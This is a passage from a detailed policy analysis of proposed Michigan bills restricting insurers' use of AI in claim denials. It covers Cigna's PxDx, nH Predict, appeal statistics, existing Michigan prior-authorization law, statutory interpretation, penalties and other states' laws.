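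Cigna says PxDx is a simple code-matching tool and not AI. That description is fair, but it does not address the complaint about the doctors. A doctor who signs a denial in one second has not read the patient's file, whatever software prepared the batch. Potter reported in late September 2026 that Cigna was still fighting the suit.

The US Department of Labor made similar allegations in a 2023 suit against UMR, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that administers employers' self-insured plans. The department alleged that UMR denied emergency room claims based only on diagnosis codes and, for about three years, denied every claim for certain urine drug tests without determining whether the tests were medically necessary. A fixed rule could produce both kinds of denial without AI.

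Neither PxDx nor UMR's alleged rules would have counted as AI in the NAIC survey, because people set the steps in advance. These cases are good evidence that insurers can use software to refuse care in bulk without looking at individual patients, but poor evidence about learned models. nH Predict is a learned model, but the dispute is over how closely employees followed its projections. A third problem is the threshold EviCore chose for its scoring model. A law written to address one of these practices could easily miss the others.

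### What appeals can show

Claims that AI is usually wrong tend to rely on the results of appeals. The "90 percent error rate" for nH Predict, which circulated again on social media in September 2026, comes from the complaint against UnitedHealth. The plaintiffs allege that about 90 percent of appeals against denials based on nH Predict succeeded, but that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. If both numbers are right, then out of 100,000 patients who lost coverage, about 200 appealed and 180 won. The appeals don't show how many of the other 99,800 denials were wrong. Calling 90 percent the error rate assumes that they were wrong as often as the 200 that were appealed.

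Figures for Medicare Advantage as a whole are based on far more appeals. In 2023, insurers made nearly 50 million prior authorization decisions, close to two per member, and denied 3.2 million requests, or about 6 percent. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7 percent of the denials, and 81.7 percent of those appeals succeeded. These figures come from KFF's analysis of federal data, and Potter gives rounded versions of them.

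Together, the two percentages mean that insurers or outside reviewers reversed about 9.6 percent of all denials, or roughly 306,000 of the 3.2 million in 2023. Of every 1,000 denials, 883 went unchallenged and 117 were appealed, about 96 of them successfully.

The true error rate could be much higher than 9.6 percent, because a patient who doesn't appeal may still have needed the care. Some patients don't know they can appeal, and others are too sick or pay for the treatment themselves, as Lokken's family did. If a quarter of the 883 unchallenged denials were wrong, about 317 in 1,000 denials would be wrong overall, or 32 percent. The rate would be 82 percent if unchallenged denials were wrong as often as appealed ones, but that is unlikely because patients and doctors have more reason to appeal when they have a strong case.

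The true rate could also be lower, because an insurer may reverse a denial that was correct given the information it had at the time. If a doctor's office leaves the physical therapy records out of an MRI request and includes them in the appeal, the insurer may have been right both to refuse the request and to approve it on appeal. If half of the 96 reversals came from new documents, the insurer would have misjudged only 48 of the 1,000 requests on the original file. An insurer may also reverse a denial because fighting the claim costs more than paying it or, as the plaintiffs allege of Humana, because it wants to avoid a ruling.

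A denial caused by a missing document can harm a patient as much as one caused by bad judgment, since either can delay a scan the patient needs. A count of patients who went without needed care would include these cases, but a count of reviewers' errors would not. Arguments over the accuracy of insurers' decisions often mix these two measures.

None of these figures shows whether AI makes wrongful denials more common. The national numbers combine decisions by people, fixed rules and learned models, and if insurers' descriptions are accurate, people made most of the denials. The nH Predict figures cover one model but include no comparison with similar patients whose reviewers didn't use it. A fair test would have independent doctors examine a random sample of denials, including ones nobody appealed, from reviewers who used the software and reviewers who didn't. Documents in the UnitedHealth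 case may allow a rough before-and-after comparison, because the court ordered the company to produce its policies on skilled nursing facility care back to January 2017.

### Doctors' fears and insurers' promises

In a December 2024 American Medical Association survey of 1,000 physicians, 61 percent said they were concerned that insurers' use of AI was increasing prior authorization denials. The survey is better evidence of doctors' distrust than of the software's effects, because doctors usually can't see whether software played a part in a particular denial, and the association campaigns against prior authorization in general. Their concern still deserves some weight, since they see the results of these decisions every day.

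Insurers say that AI mainly helps them approve care faster, and the NAIC survey supports this description of how they use it. Several respondents in the study by DeFrain and colleagues also described tools that only gather information for a clinician. An automatic approval can save a patient days of waiting for an MRI and spare the doctor's staff a phone call.

In June 2025 AHIP, the insurers' trade association, announced a set of commitments on prior authorization. One was that in 2027 insurers would issue at least 80 percent of electronic approvals in real time, provided that the doctor had sent all the necessary records. This would be an improvement for many patients. But meeting the goal wouldn't show much about how often insurers deny requests, because the 80 percent is a share of approvals. Out of 1,000 requests, an insurer that approved 900 and denied 100 could meet the goal with 720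 instant approvals, and an insurer that approved 700 and denied 300 could meet it with 560.

Keeping the promise also doesn't require AI. A fixed rule can approve a routine scan in real time if the request arrives in a form the software can read. Electronic forms and shorter lists of treatments that need authorization might reduce delays as much as a predictive model would. To judge the promise in 2027, regulators would need the number of requests, approvals and denials, as well as the speed of the answers.

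Medicare is testing AI in prior authorization through a program called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). The trial began in January 2026 in six states, not including Michigan. It covers selected services in traditional Medicare, where prior authorization has been rare. Traditional Medicare had fewer than 400,000 prior authorization reviews in 2023, or about one for every hundred people covered. Technology companies review requests using AI and other tools, but a human clinician must make any decision to refuse payment.

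Medicare pays these companies a share of the money their reviews save, which gives them a reason to find unnecessary care but also to refuse care that patients need. Lower spending in the six states would therefore not be enough to show that the reviews were accurate. The appeals would help show whether they were, as would comparing what happened to patients after a refusal, particularly those who never appealed.

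## What does Michigan already require of insurers that use AI?

Michigan regulates health insurers' use of AI mainly through laws that don't mention AI. Under one of them, only a licensed physician can deny a prior authorization request, or a pharmacist or physician if the request is for a drug, so software can't deny one on its own. None of these laws requires insurers to tell patients that software was used in a decision, although the state's insurance regulator has asked insurers to.

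### The 2024 bulletin

The regulator made that request in August 2024 in a bulletin to every licensed insurer in the state, including health maintenance organizations and dental plans. DIFS's *Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers* (2024) follows a model bulletin that the NAIC adopted in December 2023 for states to issue as their own. The Michigan bulletin applies existing insurance law to AI instead of creating a new standard. An insurer's decisions must not be "inaccurate, arbitrary, capricious, or unfairly discriminatory," whatever tools it uses. An insurer that arbitrarily refuses to cover an MRI therefore can't use its software's role in the decision as a defense.

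DIFS defines an AI system as a machine-based system whose output, such as a prediction, recommendation or text, influences decisions. That covers both EviCore's approval scores and a summary that a language model writes for a nurse. It's less clear whether fixed if-then rules count. They fit this definition, but DIFS separately defines AI by functions such as reasoning and learning, which fixed rules don't perform.

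DIFS expects each insurer to have a written program for using AI responsibly, run by senior managers who answer to the board. The insurer should test its models, for example by comparing their results with experts' judgments, and keep checking them for "model drift," a decline in performance as conditions change. It should also check that any contractor's software meets the legal standards that apply to the insurer. Where appropriate, its contracts should let it audit the contractor and should require the contractor to cooperate with regulators.

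Each insurer decides how strict its controls should be based on its own assessment of the risk to consumers, including how much people are involved in the final decision. An insurer could therefore justify light controls on software that only approves requests, even though its approval threshold can affect the number of denials. The program's narrow purpose is to reduce "adverse consumer outcomes," which DIFS defines as decisions that harm a consumer and violate insurance standards. Lawful denials would not count, even if new software increased their number.

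The bulletin is more demanding about what insurers should be ready to show DIFS. In an investigation or a market conduct action, which looks at how an insurer treats its customers, DIFS may ask for the written program, a list of the insurer's predictive models, the data behind them, the thresholds the insurer uses, test results and vendor contracts. With that information, DIFS could examine a setting like EviCore's "dial," which the NAIC survey did not cover. Michigan Senate Democrats have also proposed Senate Bill 548, which would create a framework for market conduct examinations, and Senate Bill 547, which would strengthen compliance with utilization review rules.

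### Must insurers tell patients?

Under item 1.9 of the bulletin, an insurer's program should include procedures for giving "notice to impacted consumers that AI Systems are in use," along with an appropriate level of information. DIFS does not specify when the notice should arrive or whether it should concern a particular decision. A general sentence about AI in a policy booklet might be enough to meet this item, but it would not tell a patient why the insurer refused an MRI.

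Fox 47 News reported in March 2026 that no regulations require insurers to disclose whether they use AI to process claims. The report didn't mention the bulletin, but its claim is still accurate because Michigan bulletins aren't binding. Under the Michigan Legislature's *Administrative Procedures Act of 1969*, a bulletin is "merely advisory" and an agency can't enforce it. An agency also can't rely on one to support a decision that is open to judicial review, and a court can't use one to uphold that decision. The act also prohibits agencies from adopting a guideline in place of a formal rule.

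DIFS didn't present the bulletin as a new set of binding rules either. DIFS (2024) quotes its director, Anita Fox, as saying that the bulletin "clarifies DIFS' expectations," and the bulletin's closing paragraphs let insurers show that they comply with the law by other means. DIFS therefore could not fine an insurer merely for ignoring item 1.9. It would have to base its case on a violation of a statute, such as the state's ban on unfair claims practices. The bulletin still appears to be current, since DIFS's *2024 Bulletins* (2024) lists no replacement.

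Fox 47 went too far in adding that there is "no way of knowing" how many insurers use AI to process claims, because regulators in 16 other states had already asked insurers about it, and DIFS can ask too. Michigan insurers must also report to the state on their corporate governance, and DIFS interprets this duty to include their governance of AI that affects consumers. Such a report might describe a company's AI committee, but it would not show a patient, or even DIFS, whether software had flagged a particular request.

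### Denials before treatment

Public Act 60 of 2022 added a binding prior authorization law to Michigan's *Insurance Code of 1956* as section 2212e. The law covers individual and group health insurance policies, health maintenance organization contracts, and the self-funded plans that the state and local governments provide for their employees. It excludes Medicaid, and DIFS's *Prior Authorization FAQ* (2023) explains that it doesn't cover Medicare Advantage either.

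An insurer has seven calendar days to respond to an ordinary request and 72 hours to respond to an urgent one. If it misses the deadline, the law treats the request as granted. The insurer can also meet the deadline by asking for more information, which gives it another seven days or 72 hours once the doctor replies. Suppose a doctor requests the MRI for back pain on June 1, the insurer asks for the physical therapy records on June 7, and the doctor's office sends them on June 10. The insurer then has until June 17 to decide. Software that catches the missing records on June 1 could save the patient almost a week.

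The law also requires the medical criteria to be evidence-based and approved by a committee of clinicians. The organization that develops them may not receive direct payments that depend on the outcome of the decision, unless the insurer or its reviewer writes its own criteria after consulting practicing clinicians. The criteria must also allow exceptions in individual cases. A rule that refuses every MRI before six weeks of physical therapy, no matter how severe the symptoms, would be hard to reconcile with that requirement.

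These requirements are easier to apply to a written rule than to a predictive model. A model that estimates the chance of approval from past decisions isn't a clinical criterion, so the law doesn't clearly require an insurer to publish it or have clinicians approve it. An insurer that denied a request because of the model's score would probably break the law, because the decision would not rest on approved criteria. Using the score to choose which requests a doctor sees is easier to defend.

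The strongest limit on AI is that a licensed physician must make any adverse determination on a request for care other than drugs, under the general direction of the insurer's medical director. The physician may hold a license from another state and needn't specialize in the patient's condition. The law doesn't set a minimum time for this first review or expressly require the physician to read the medical records. EviCore's reported pace allowed doctors at most four minutes per case on average. If a doctor spends that long on a case and accepts the software's recommendation, it is hard to tell whether the doctor or the software made the decision, and the section doesn't provide a test for this.

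The physician rule may cover more than medical judgments. *Prior Authorization Requirements*, a 2023 summary by the Michigan Legislature's nonpartisan Senate staff, quotes the definition of "adverse determination" that the section borrows from elsewhere in the code. That definition includes denials made because a person isn't eligible for coverage. Read literally, the law might require a physician to approve a denial when software finds that the patient's policy has lapsed. But the section defines prior authorization in terms of medical necessity and appropriateness, which suggests a narrower reading.

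The rules for an internal appeal are stricter. The reviewer can't have taken part in the original denial or have a direct financial stake in the appeal. The reviewer must also consider all the relevant medical records the patient's providers supplied. The insurer needs a physician in the relevant specialty to uphold the denial, or one in a similar specialty if it can't find a match in time. If a summarizing tool misreads a patient's records, the patient has a right to a full review, but only after appealing.

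These requirements all concern prior authorization. DIFS applies Section 2212e even to requests a doctor makes while the patient is already receiving care, but the physician rule doesn't cover ordinary claims for payment. The section would not have required a physician to read the file before an insurer denied a claim in a PxDx-style batch.

Every June, insurers must report to DIFS how many prior authorization requests they received and denied, how many appeals they received, and how many denials they reversed. They must also list the ten services they denied most often and the ten most common reasons for denial. Chatlani (2025), in *States try to curtail health insurers' claim denials, with mixed results*, names Michigan among the states that have given regulators more access to this kind of data. But insurers don't have to disclose their use of AI in these reports. The law also keeps each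 insurer's figures confidential and requires DIFS to publish only combined totals, so the public can't use the reports to compare insurers that rely heavily on software with those that don't.

### Independent review

The Michigan Legislature's *Patient's Right to Independent Review Act* (2000) governs the external review that patients can request from DIFS. If the dispute is medical, DIFS assigns it to an independent review organization. The reviewer must be an expert in treating the patient's condition and must have spent most of their working time in the previous year actively practicing in the relevant specialty. The insurer's earlier conclusions don't bind the reviewer.

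DIFS has five business days to check a request. The reviewer then has 14 days to make a recommendation, and DIFS has another seven business days to decide, so the process should take about a month. In an urgent case before treatment, the reviewer must make a recommendation within 36 hours of the request, and DIFS must decide within 24 hours after that.

The insurer must give the reviewer the documents and "any information considered" in making the denial. This could include an AI-written summary that the insurer's doctor read. It is less clear whether it includes a score used only to send the request to that doctor, because the insurer could argue that nobody considered the score in making the decision. The act doesn't say that the patient must receive a copy of this material. Still, the reviewer decides whether the patient needs the care, and can reverse a denial without knowing whether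 the insurer used AI.

The number of external appeals in Michigan rose about 57 percent from 2023 to 2025. It rose 22 percent in 2024, according to a November 2025 DIFS announcement, and another 29 percent in 2025, according to DIFS (2026). DIFS credits growing use of the right to appeal and has run a campaign to publicize that right, but the campaign began only in November 2025. More denials or greater public anger at insurers could also have contributed.

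The announcements don't include the number of appeals or how many succeeded, though the act requires review organizations and insurers to report both numbers to DIFS at least once a year. Chatlani reported that Pennsylvania's insurance department overturned half of 517 denials in the first year of its external review program. A similar figure for each Michigan insurer would help identify which insurers' denials are least reliable, but not whether software caused the errors.

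The act also lets DIFS fine an insurer up to $25,000 for a first offense of deliberately refusing to pay for a covered benefit. For a third offense or a deliberate pattern of refusals, the maximum is $280,000 or the full amount the insurer owed for the denied care, whichever is greater. Software that refused thousands of valid claims could create such a pattern, but DIFS would have to show that the insurer acted deliberately, and the insurer could answer that it had trusted a faulty model.

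### Medicaid plans

Federal rules provide the main protection in the private Medicaid plans that HB 4537 would cover. Under 42 CFR 438.210, an individual with appropriate expertise in the patient's medical needs must make any decision to deny a request or approve less care than the doctor asked for. "Individual" most naturally means a person, so software can't lawfully make that decision alone. But the reviewer can use software, as under Michigan's rule for private insurance. From 2026, federal rules also require Medicaid plans to decide faster and give specific reasons for denials, Chatlani reported.

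The state can set further terms through its contracts with the plans, which serve nearly 2 million people. The state health department awarded the current contracts for five years, with up to three one-year extensions (MDHHS, 2024). Earlier contracts required a health care professional with relevant clinical expertise to make utilization decisions. It is unclear whether the current contracts have any terms on AI. If they don't, the department could seek to amend them to require disclosure, without waiting for the Legislature.

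A federal requirement has also made some denial rates public. For 2025, Molina Healthcare's *Prior Authorizations* page shows that its Michigan Medicaid plan approved 85 percent of 76,552 standard requests. UnitedHealthcare's *Michigan prior authorization annual summary* (2026) shows full or partial denials for 9.47 percent of 80,959 requests. CareSource's *Michigan Medicaid 2025 Interoperability Prior Authorization Report* shows a 25 percent denial rate for a much smaller plan. CareSource's Michigan plan for people who buy their own insurance denied 28 percent, according to its *Michigan Marketplace 2025 Interoperability Prior Authorization Report*.

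CareSource's Medicaid plan denied requests more than two and a half times as often as UnitedHealthcare's. That doesn't mean UnitedHealthcare's decisions were more accurate, because the plans may require authorization for different services or receive requests of different quality. The insurers' reports also can't show what AI contributed to the decisions. *Public prior authorization data short on insight*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports KFF's criticism that insurers don't have to break the numbers down by service or give the reasons for denials.

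### What a patient can find out

A Michigan patient whose insurer refuses to authorize an MRI can learn quite a lot about the medical grounds for the decision, but little about the software:

- A private insurer covered by section 2212e must give the patient its reasons, the criteria behind them, and a description of any further documents that would support an appeal.
- The patient can look up the insurer's prior authorization requirements and clinical criteria online. Criteria licensed from another company may be behind a password.
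- In most private plans, federal rules let the patient request the documents relevant to a denied claim, free of charge. These may reveal an AI-written summary, but an insurer could dispute whether a score or threshold is relevant.
- The patient has no clear right under Michigan law to know whether software scored the request, what score it received, or whether a different threshold would have led to automatic approval.
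- Public data don't show how often an insurer's AI-assisted denials turn out to be wrong, or how that compares with denials in which AI played no part.

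## What would the bills forbid in practice?

Under both bills, an insurer or Medicaid plan may not "deny, modify, or delay a claim based on a review using artificial intelligence." On a narrow reading, this would forbid little more than letting a machine-learning model deny, reduce or delay a claim by itself. On a broad reading, it would forbid almost any denial after software has processed the claim file, even if a doctor made the decision.

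The bills do not define these words, so a court would start from the general rule in the Michigan Legislature's *Revised Statutes of 1846* that words in a statute have their common meaning unless they are technical or have acquired a particular meaning in law. "Claim" has probably acquired a particular legal meaning, but "artificial intelligence" may not have.

### "Claim"

The Michigan Legislature uses "claim" in the Insurance Code's prompt-payment rules to mean a provider's bill for "services rendered." A "clean claim," one complete enough to pay, has to list the date of service and, where necessary, show that the provider obtained prior authorization. A request for prior authorization can't fit that description, because the patient has not had the treatment yet. When the Legislature regulated prior authorization in 2022, it used the word "requests" instead. *The Social Welfare Act* (1939),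 the Medicaid statute that HB 4537 would amend, also treats a claim as a bill for care already given.

The federal rule for employers' health plans, eCFR's *Claims procedure*, treats a request for required advance approval as a type of claim, called a "pre-service claim." An insurer that covers a company's employees may therefore have to treat the same form as a "request" under Michigan law and a "claim" under the federal rule. If a doctor requests the MRI for back pain on June 1, the insurer has until June 8 to respond under Michigan law and until June 16 to decide under the federal rule.

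If the Michigan meaning applies, the ban starts only when the imaging center sends its bill. It would not affect prior authorization, a main subject of the Fox 47 story. Software still couldn't lawfully refuse the MRI request by itself, but only because existing rules require a person to make that decision.

The best argument for the broader meaning is the verbs. A 2025 Texas bill on utilization review, summarized in Texas Policy Research's *HB 4018*, also dealt with denying, delaying or modifying, but it applied those verbs to health care rather than claims. If Michigan's drafters borrowed the verbs from a similar bill, they may have meant to cover treatment requests too. Still, they wrote "claim," and courts usually assume that a legislature knows how its own code uses a word, so the narrow meaning is more likely to prevail.

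### "Based on a review using artificial intelligence"

"Based on" could mean that AI was the only ground for a denial, that it was the deciding factor, or that it contributed in any way. The Texas bill avoided this ambiguity by forbidding the use of AI as the "sole basis" for a decision, but Michigan's bills have no such qualifier.

The U.S. Supreme Court interpreted a similar phrase in *Safeco Insurance Co. of America v. Burr* (2007). Federal law required car insurers to notify customers of unfavorable decisions "based in whole or in part on" a credit report. The Court held that "based on" normally indicates a but-for cause, meaning the decision would have been different without the report. GEICO had used Ajene Edo's credit score when setting his premium, but it owed him no notice because a neutral score would have led to the same premium.

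The ruling could persuade a Michigan court but wouldn't bind one interpreting a Michigan statute. The Supreme Court has since extended the same approach to causal language in statutes generally. Sperino (2023), in *The Causation Canon*, criticizes this extension, arguing that the presumption did not exist until 2013 and that the Court's earlier cases disprove its claim to follow a long tradition.

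A but-for test also needs a baseline. Suppose a model scores 1,000 bills, pays 700 automatically and sends 300 to staff, and a doctor refuses one of the 300. The patient can argue that a better score would have led to payment. The insurer can answer that without the model, a doctor would have reviewed the bill anyway and refused it. In *Safeco*, the Court compared Edo's premium with what he would have paid if GEICO had ignored his credit history, not if he had had the best possible score. The insurer would win by that reasoning, unless the score influenced the doctor.

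The wording of the Michigan sentence is more favorable to the patient. It covers a denial based on a review that used AI, even if the AI wasn't the reason for the denial. If a doctor reads an AI summary of the patient's chart and then refuses to pay, the refusal is based on a review that used AI, even if the summary was accurate and the doctor would have refused without it. To avoid this result, a court would have to interpret "a review using artificial intelligence" as a review that AI carries out. Judges might do so if the literal meaning seemed unreasonable, but "using" is an odd word for that idea.

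Whether software that follows fixed rules counts as AI is a separate question. Michigan has defined AI in at least one statute, the *Michigan Campaign Finance Act* (1976). Under that definition, a system must make predictions, recommendations or decisions, turn what it perceives into models through automated analysis, and use "model inference" to produce options. Software that rejects the second of two identical medical bills does not build models or use them to produce options, so it would not meet this definition.

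The House had passed a wider definition in the Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 5143* (2023), which Rheingans co-sponsored. It covered any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, which could include a check for duplicate medical bills. The narrower definition, now in the campaign finance act, doesn't govern insurance, but a court might look to it for guidance. Most people probably wouldn't call a duplicate check artificial intelligence either. A table of points that developers derived from a learned model and then froze is harder to classify, because it works as a fixed rule but no person worked it out.

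### "Modify" and "delay"

Downcoding is the clearest example of modifying a claim. Suppose a doctor bills $200 for a complex visit, but the insurer's model reclassifies it as a simple one and the insurer pays $130. Even a narrow reading of "modify" would cover this, though the insurer has not denied the claim.

A broad reading would also cover changes that help the provider, such as correcting a mistyped procedure code so that the insurer can pay. Michigan law normally requires an insurer to pay for the valid items on a bill instead of rejecting the whole bill because other items are defective. Under the broad reading, a model that separated the valid items from the defective ones might be modifying the claim.

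"Delay" could mean missing a legal deadline or adding any wait at all. The Insurance Code gives insurers 45 days to pay a clean claim, after which they owe 12 percent annual interest, or about $12 on a $1,200 medical bill paid 30 days late. If "delay" means missing this deadline, an insurer could use a model to hold a claim for six weeks without breaking the proposed law.

A fraud investigation can affect whether the 45-day deadline applies. MCCMH (2025), the public mental health agency in Macomb County, does not count a bill as a clean claim if the provider is under investigation for fraud or the bill is under review for medical necessity. A payer with that definition can hold such a bill for more than 45 days without being late. The Insurance Code's definition contains no express exception for fraud investigations, so private insurers have a weaker argument that a long hold is not a delay.

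Sorting claims into faster and slower queues raises the baseline problem again. Suppose an insurer uses a model to pay most claims at once and leaves the rest for staff, who take five days. The claims left for staff take longer than the others, but perhaps no longer than all claims would take without the model. If a court still called that a delay, the insurer could comply by making every claim wait five days.

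### Five cases

The table uses the same narrow and broad readings throughout. In the narrow reading, a claim is a request for payment for past treatment, AI means software that learns from data, the AI must carry out the review itself, and a delay means a missed deadline. In the broad reading, a claim can also be a prior authorization request, AI also includes software that follows fixed rules, any use of AI in the review counts, and any added wait is a delay.

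| Case | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed rule rejects a duplicate bill | Allowed, because the rule is not AI | Forbidden, because software denied the claim |
| A model approves a scan | Allowed | Allowed, because an approval is not a denial, change or delay |
| A model flags a prior authorization request, and a nurse passes it to a doctor, who denies it | Allowed, because the request is not a claim and the doctor carried out the review | Forbidden, because the model was part of the review |
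| A doctor refuses to pay a hospital bill after reading an AI summary of the chart | Allowed, because the doctor carried out the review | Forbidden, because the review used AI |
| A fraud model pauses payment of a bill | Allowed until the payment deadline, then forbidden unless a person has reviewed the bill and taken over the decision | Forbidden from the start of the pause |

A court could interpret some words narrowly and others broadly. The most likely combination is a narrow reading of "claim" and "artificial intelligence" and a literal reading of "using." The insurer could then keep its duplicate check, its automatic approvals and its flags on prior authorization requests, but the doctor who read the summary before refusing the hospital bill would have broken the law. Whether the fraud pause was legal would depend on the meaning of "delay."

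That would be a strange outcome for bills whose sponsor promoted them by saying that AI is not a physician. The ban would not cover prior authorization requests, which keep patients waiting for treatment, and would mainly affect payment disputes, including those over suspected fraud. In the NAIC survey, insurers used AI far more often to flag suspicious claims than to review prior authorization requests for denial.

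### Arguments for and against a flat ban

A flat ban is easy to state and, if read broadly, closes a loophole in laws that require a human decision. An insurer can satisfy those laws just by having a person sign each decision. HealthLeaders, citing ProPublica's investigation of Cigna's PxDx system, reported that Cigna denied 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022. Reviews averaged 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours of doctors' time in total. One doctor denied roughly 60,000 claims in a month.

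If the law only required a doctor to make the decision, regulators would have to work out how much attention the doctor must give each claim. A ban on any AI in a review that leads to a denial avoids this problem, because a doctor's signature can't make an AI-assisted denial legal. The ban doesn't apply to approvals, so in principle patients could still benefit from faster answers.

However, this advantage depends on the broad reading. If a court protected useful software by limiting the ban to reviews that AI carries out itself, an insurer could have a doctor merely sign the model's recommendation and call the review human.

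The broad reading could also slow approvals, even though it doesn't forbid them. If prior authorization requests count as claims, and a model approves 700 of 1,000 requests and leaves 300 for people to review, then every denial among the 300 follows an AI review and carries a legal risk. The insurer could avoid that risk by dropping the model and having people review all 1,000. At EviCore's reported pace of 15 decisions an hour, human review would grow from 20 hours to about 67, and the 700 patients the model would have approved instantly would have to wait.

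A broad ban would discourage some software that protects patients. An insurer might use a language model to check each draft denial against the medical record for evidence that the doctor missed. If the model found the missing note about physical therapy, the insurer would approve the MRI. If it found nothing, the denial would stand but would now be based on a review that used AI, so the insurer would be legally safer if it never ran the check.

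An insurer might also relabel its software. Cigna (2023) said that PxDx is neither AI nor an algorithm. The second claim is hard to accept, since comparing codes according to fixed instructions is an algorithm in the ordinary sense. A company with a learned model could also try to escape the ban by converting it into a long list of fixed rules.

Cigna also says that PxDx covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, such as vitamin D screening, and automatically pays 94 percent of the claims it checks. Doctors can resubmit a denied claim with a corrected diagnosis code, and patients normally owe nothing extra if their provider is in network. These points make PxDx less of a threat to patients than software that ends a hospital or rehabilitation stay, but they don't show that anyone looked at the individual claims it rejected. If the Michigan ban doesn't cover software that follows fixed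 rules, it would still allow this kind of bulk denial and give insurers a reason to prefer cruder software.

The ban is therefore easiest to justify as a way to stop token reviews by doctors, but its wording is poorly suited to that purpose. It still permits those reviews if read narrowly, and a broad reading discourages useful checks.

### How could anyone prove a breach?

Since the bills don't require insurers to disclose their use of AI, a patient whose claim is denied would usually get a letter that doesn't mention software. If the patient is in an employer's plan, a federal regulation requires the letter to provide or offer any internal rule, guideline, protocol or "similar criterion" behind the denial. An insurer could argue that a model's score is none of these.

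The patient's right to request relevant records is more useful, because those records include anything "generated in the course of making the benefit determination," even if the insurer did not rely on it. That description fits an AI summary well, and probably a score. The patient still has to know to ask, and the rule doesn't cover people who buy their own insurance.

A doctor might be the first to notice a pattern, such as an insurer denying 40 similar claims within minutes. Michigan DIFS accepts complaints from a participating provider acting for a patient of a Michigan-licensed insurer if the patient has authorized this in writing. For Medicaid claims, a provider can seek a separate external review, in which the plan has seven business days to hand over any information it used to make the decision.

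Fast denials alone would not prove a violation of the Michigan bills. Akin's *Cigna Faces Class Action Lawsuit Regarding Automated Claims Decisions* (2023) reports that plaintiffs in a California lawsuit over PxDx cite the 1.2-second average as evidence that Cigna does not assess claims individually, as state law requires. Speed supports their central allegation that doctors didn't review the claims. Under the Michigan bills, a plaintiff would have to show that AI was involved, and a fixed rule can deny claims just as fast.

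Unlike a patient, DIFS can ask an insurer for a list of its models and their thresholds. Michigan law also requires insurers to keep every formal complaint from a patient, with the response, for two years after the year the patient filed it, so that DIFS can inspect them. An examiner could check the software's logs to see which of the denials in those files a model had scored or summarized.

On the literal reading, the logs might be enough to prove a violation. If a court required but-for causation, DIFS would also have to show that the decision would have been different without the software. DIFS could ask doctors who had not seen the scores or summaries to review a sample of the claims. If they approved many that the insurer had denied, that would be good evidence that the software affected the insurer's decisions, although doctors also disagree with one another without software.

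### What would happen to an insurer that broke the law?

Each bill would become part of an act that has a general penalty. Under the Insurance Code, after a hearing, DIFS must order an insurer that broke the law to stop. DIFS can also fine the insurer up to $1,000 for each violation, or $5,000 if the insurer knew or should have known that it was breaking the law. It can also suspend, limit or revoke the insurer's license.

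The fines in one order can't exceed $50,000, a limit an insurer would reach with ten knowing violations. If software had wrongly denied 300,000 claims, the maximum fine would be about 17 cents per claim.

Vague wording might reduce the fines further. In *Safeco*, the U.S. Supreme Court found that the insurer had not been reckless even if it had misread the law, partly because the text was unclear and no authority had explained it. The legal standard there was different, but a Michigan insurer could argue similarly against the $5,000 rate. If no court or regulator had said whether reading an AI summary counts, the insurer could say it had no reason to know it was breaking the law.

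The order to stop is a more serious threat. An insurer that knowingly disobeys it faces a fine of $20,000 for each violation, without the $50,000 limit, so a hundred further denials could cost it $2 million. DIFS can also ask the state's Court of Claims for an injunction. These powers would work better against a system that an insurer refused to turn off than against one that had already caused harm.

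Another bill, described in MichiganVotes' *2025 House Bill 4719* (2025), would increase the general civil penalties in that section of the code. The House passed it by 102 votes to 1 in September 2025, and the Senate sent it to a committee two days later. Unlike Rheingans's bills, it had a Republican sponsor and had passed one chamber, so it may have been the more realistic way to strengthen enforcement.

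HB 4537 could make it a crime for a Medicaid plan to do something for which a private insurer would face a civil fine. Under the Michigan Legislature's *The Social Welfare Act* (1939), a person who violates the act is guilty of a misdemeanor if no other penalty applies. A prosecutor would have to prove the violation beyond a reasonable doubt, and courts tend to interpret unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favor. The bill also covers the state health department, but a prosecution of the department is hard to imagine. The department would be more likely to enforce the ban through its contracts with the plans.

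A patient would probably have trouble suing over the violation itself, because Michigan courts don't recognize a private tort claim for breach of the state's insurance trade practices law, according to ALFA International's *Insurance Law*. The new section would be in another chapter of the code, so that rule might not apply. The patient could still appeal, ask for an external review or sue for the benefits the policy promised. The outcome in each case would normally depend on whether the policy covered the care, so an insurer that had used AI unlawfully could still win.

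## How have other states written such rules, and do they protect patients?

Most states that have legislated on AI in coverage decisions let insurers use it but require a person to decide whether to refuse care. Michigan's bills restrict the software but don't mention a human decision-maker. Several other states also address matters that Michigan's wording leaves out, such as which records the reviewer must consider and what the insurer must tell the patient.

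### How many states have legislated?

KFF counted nine states with laws on AI in prior authorization or claims review as of April 28, 2026. Digital Health Insights' *States are circling common regulatory approaches for AI in prior authorization* (2026) lists them as Alabama, California, Illinois, Indiana, Maryland, Nebraska, Texas, Utah and Washington. Becker's Payer Issues' *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) lists three more, Colorado, Georgia and Iowa. Minnesota's governor approved a law on May 27, according to the Minnesota Legislature's *HF4188* (2026), bringing the total to 13.

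Including Arizona would bring the total to 14, but the state's 2025 law doesn't limit AI specifically. It requires an insurer's medical director to review a claim before the company can deny it, according to Insurify's *Minnesota Moves to Ban AI Decision-Making in Health Insurance Authorizations*. Michigan already allows only physicians to deny prior authorization requests for care other than drugs, so a count that includes Arizona should arguably include Michigan too.

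Thirteen is a minimum because some states were still legislating in July. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) listed seven legislatures still in session, including Michigan's, California's and Pennsylvania's, and noted that several New York bills awaited the governor's signature.

Most proposals fail. Manatt counted 45 bills on insurers' use of AI in 2026, but its list of new laws combined with Becker's contains only nine. Both Republican-controlled states, such as Texas and Alabama, and Democratic-controlled states, such as California and Maryland, have passed such laws. The lack of Republican sponsors for Rheingans's bills therefore reflects Michigan politics more than any settled Republican view of the subject.

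A state can also set rules as an employer. In September 2026 Connecticut announced AI rules for its employees' health plans (Golvala, 2026, *CT announces AI regulations for state employee health plans*). The state's comptroller, Sean Scanlon, hopes the legislature will extend such rules to every plan the state regulates. Michigan could probably set similar rules for its own employees' plans through its contracts with the companies that run them.

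### Requiring a person to decide

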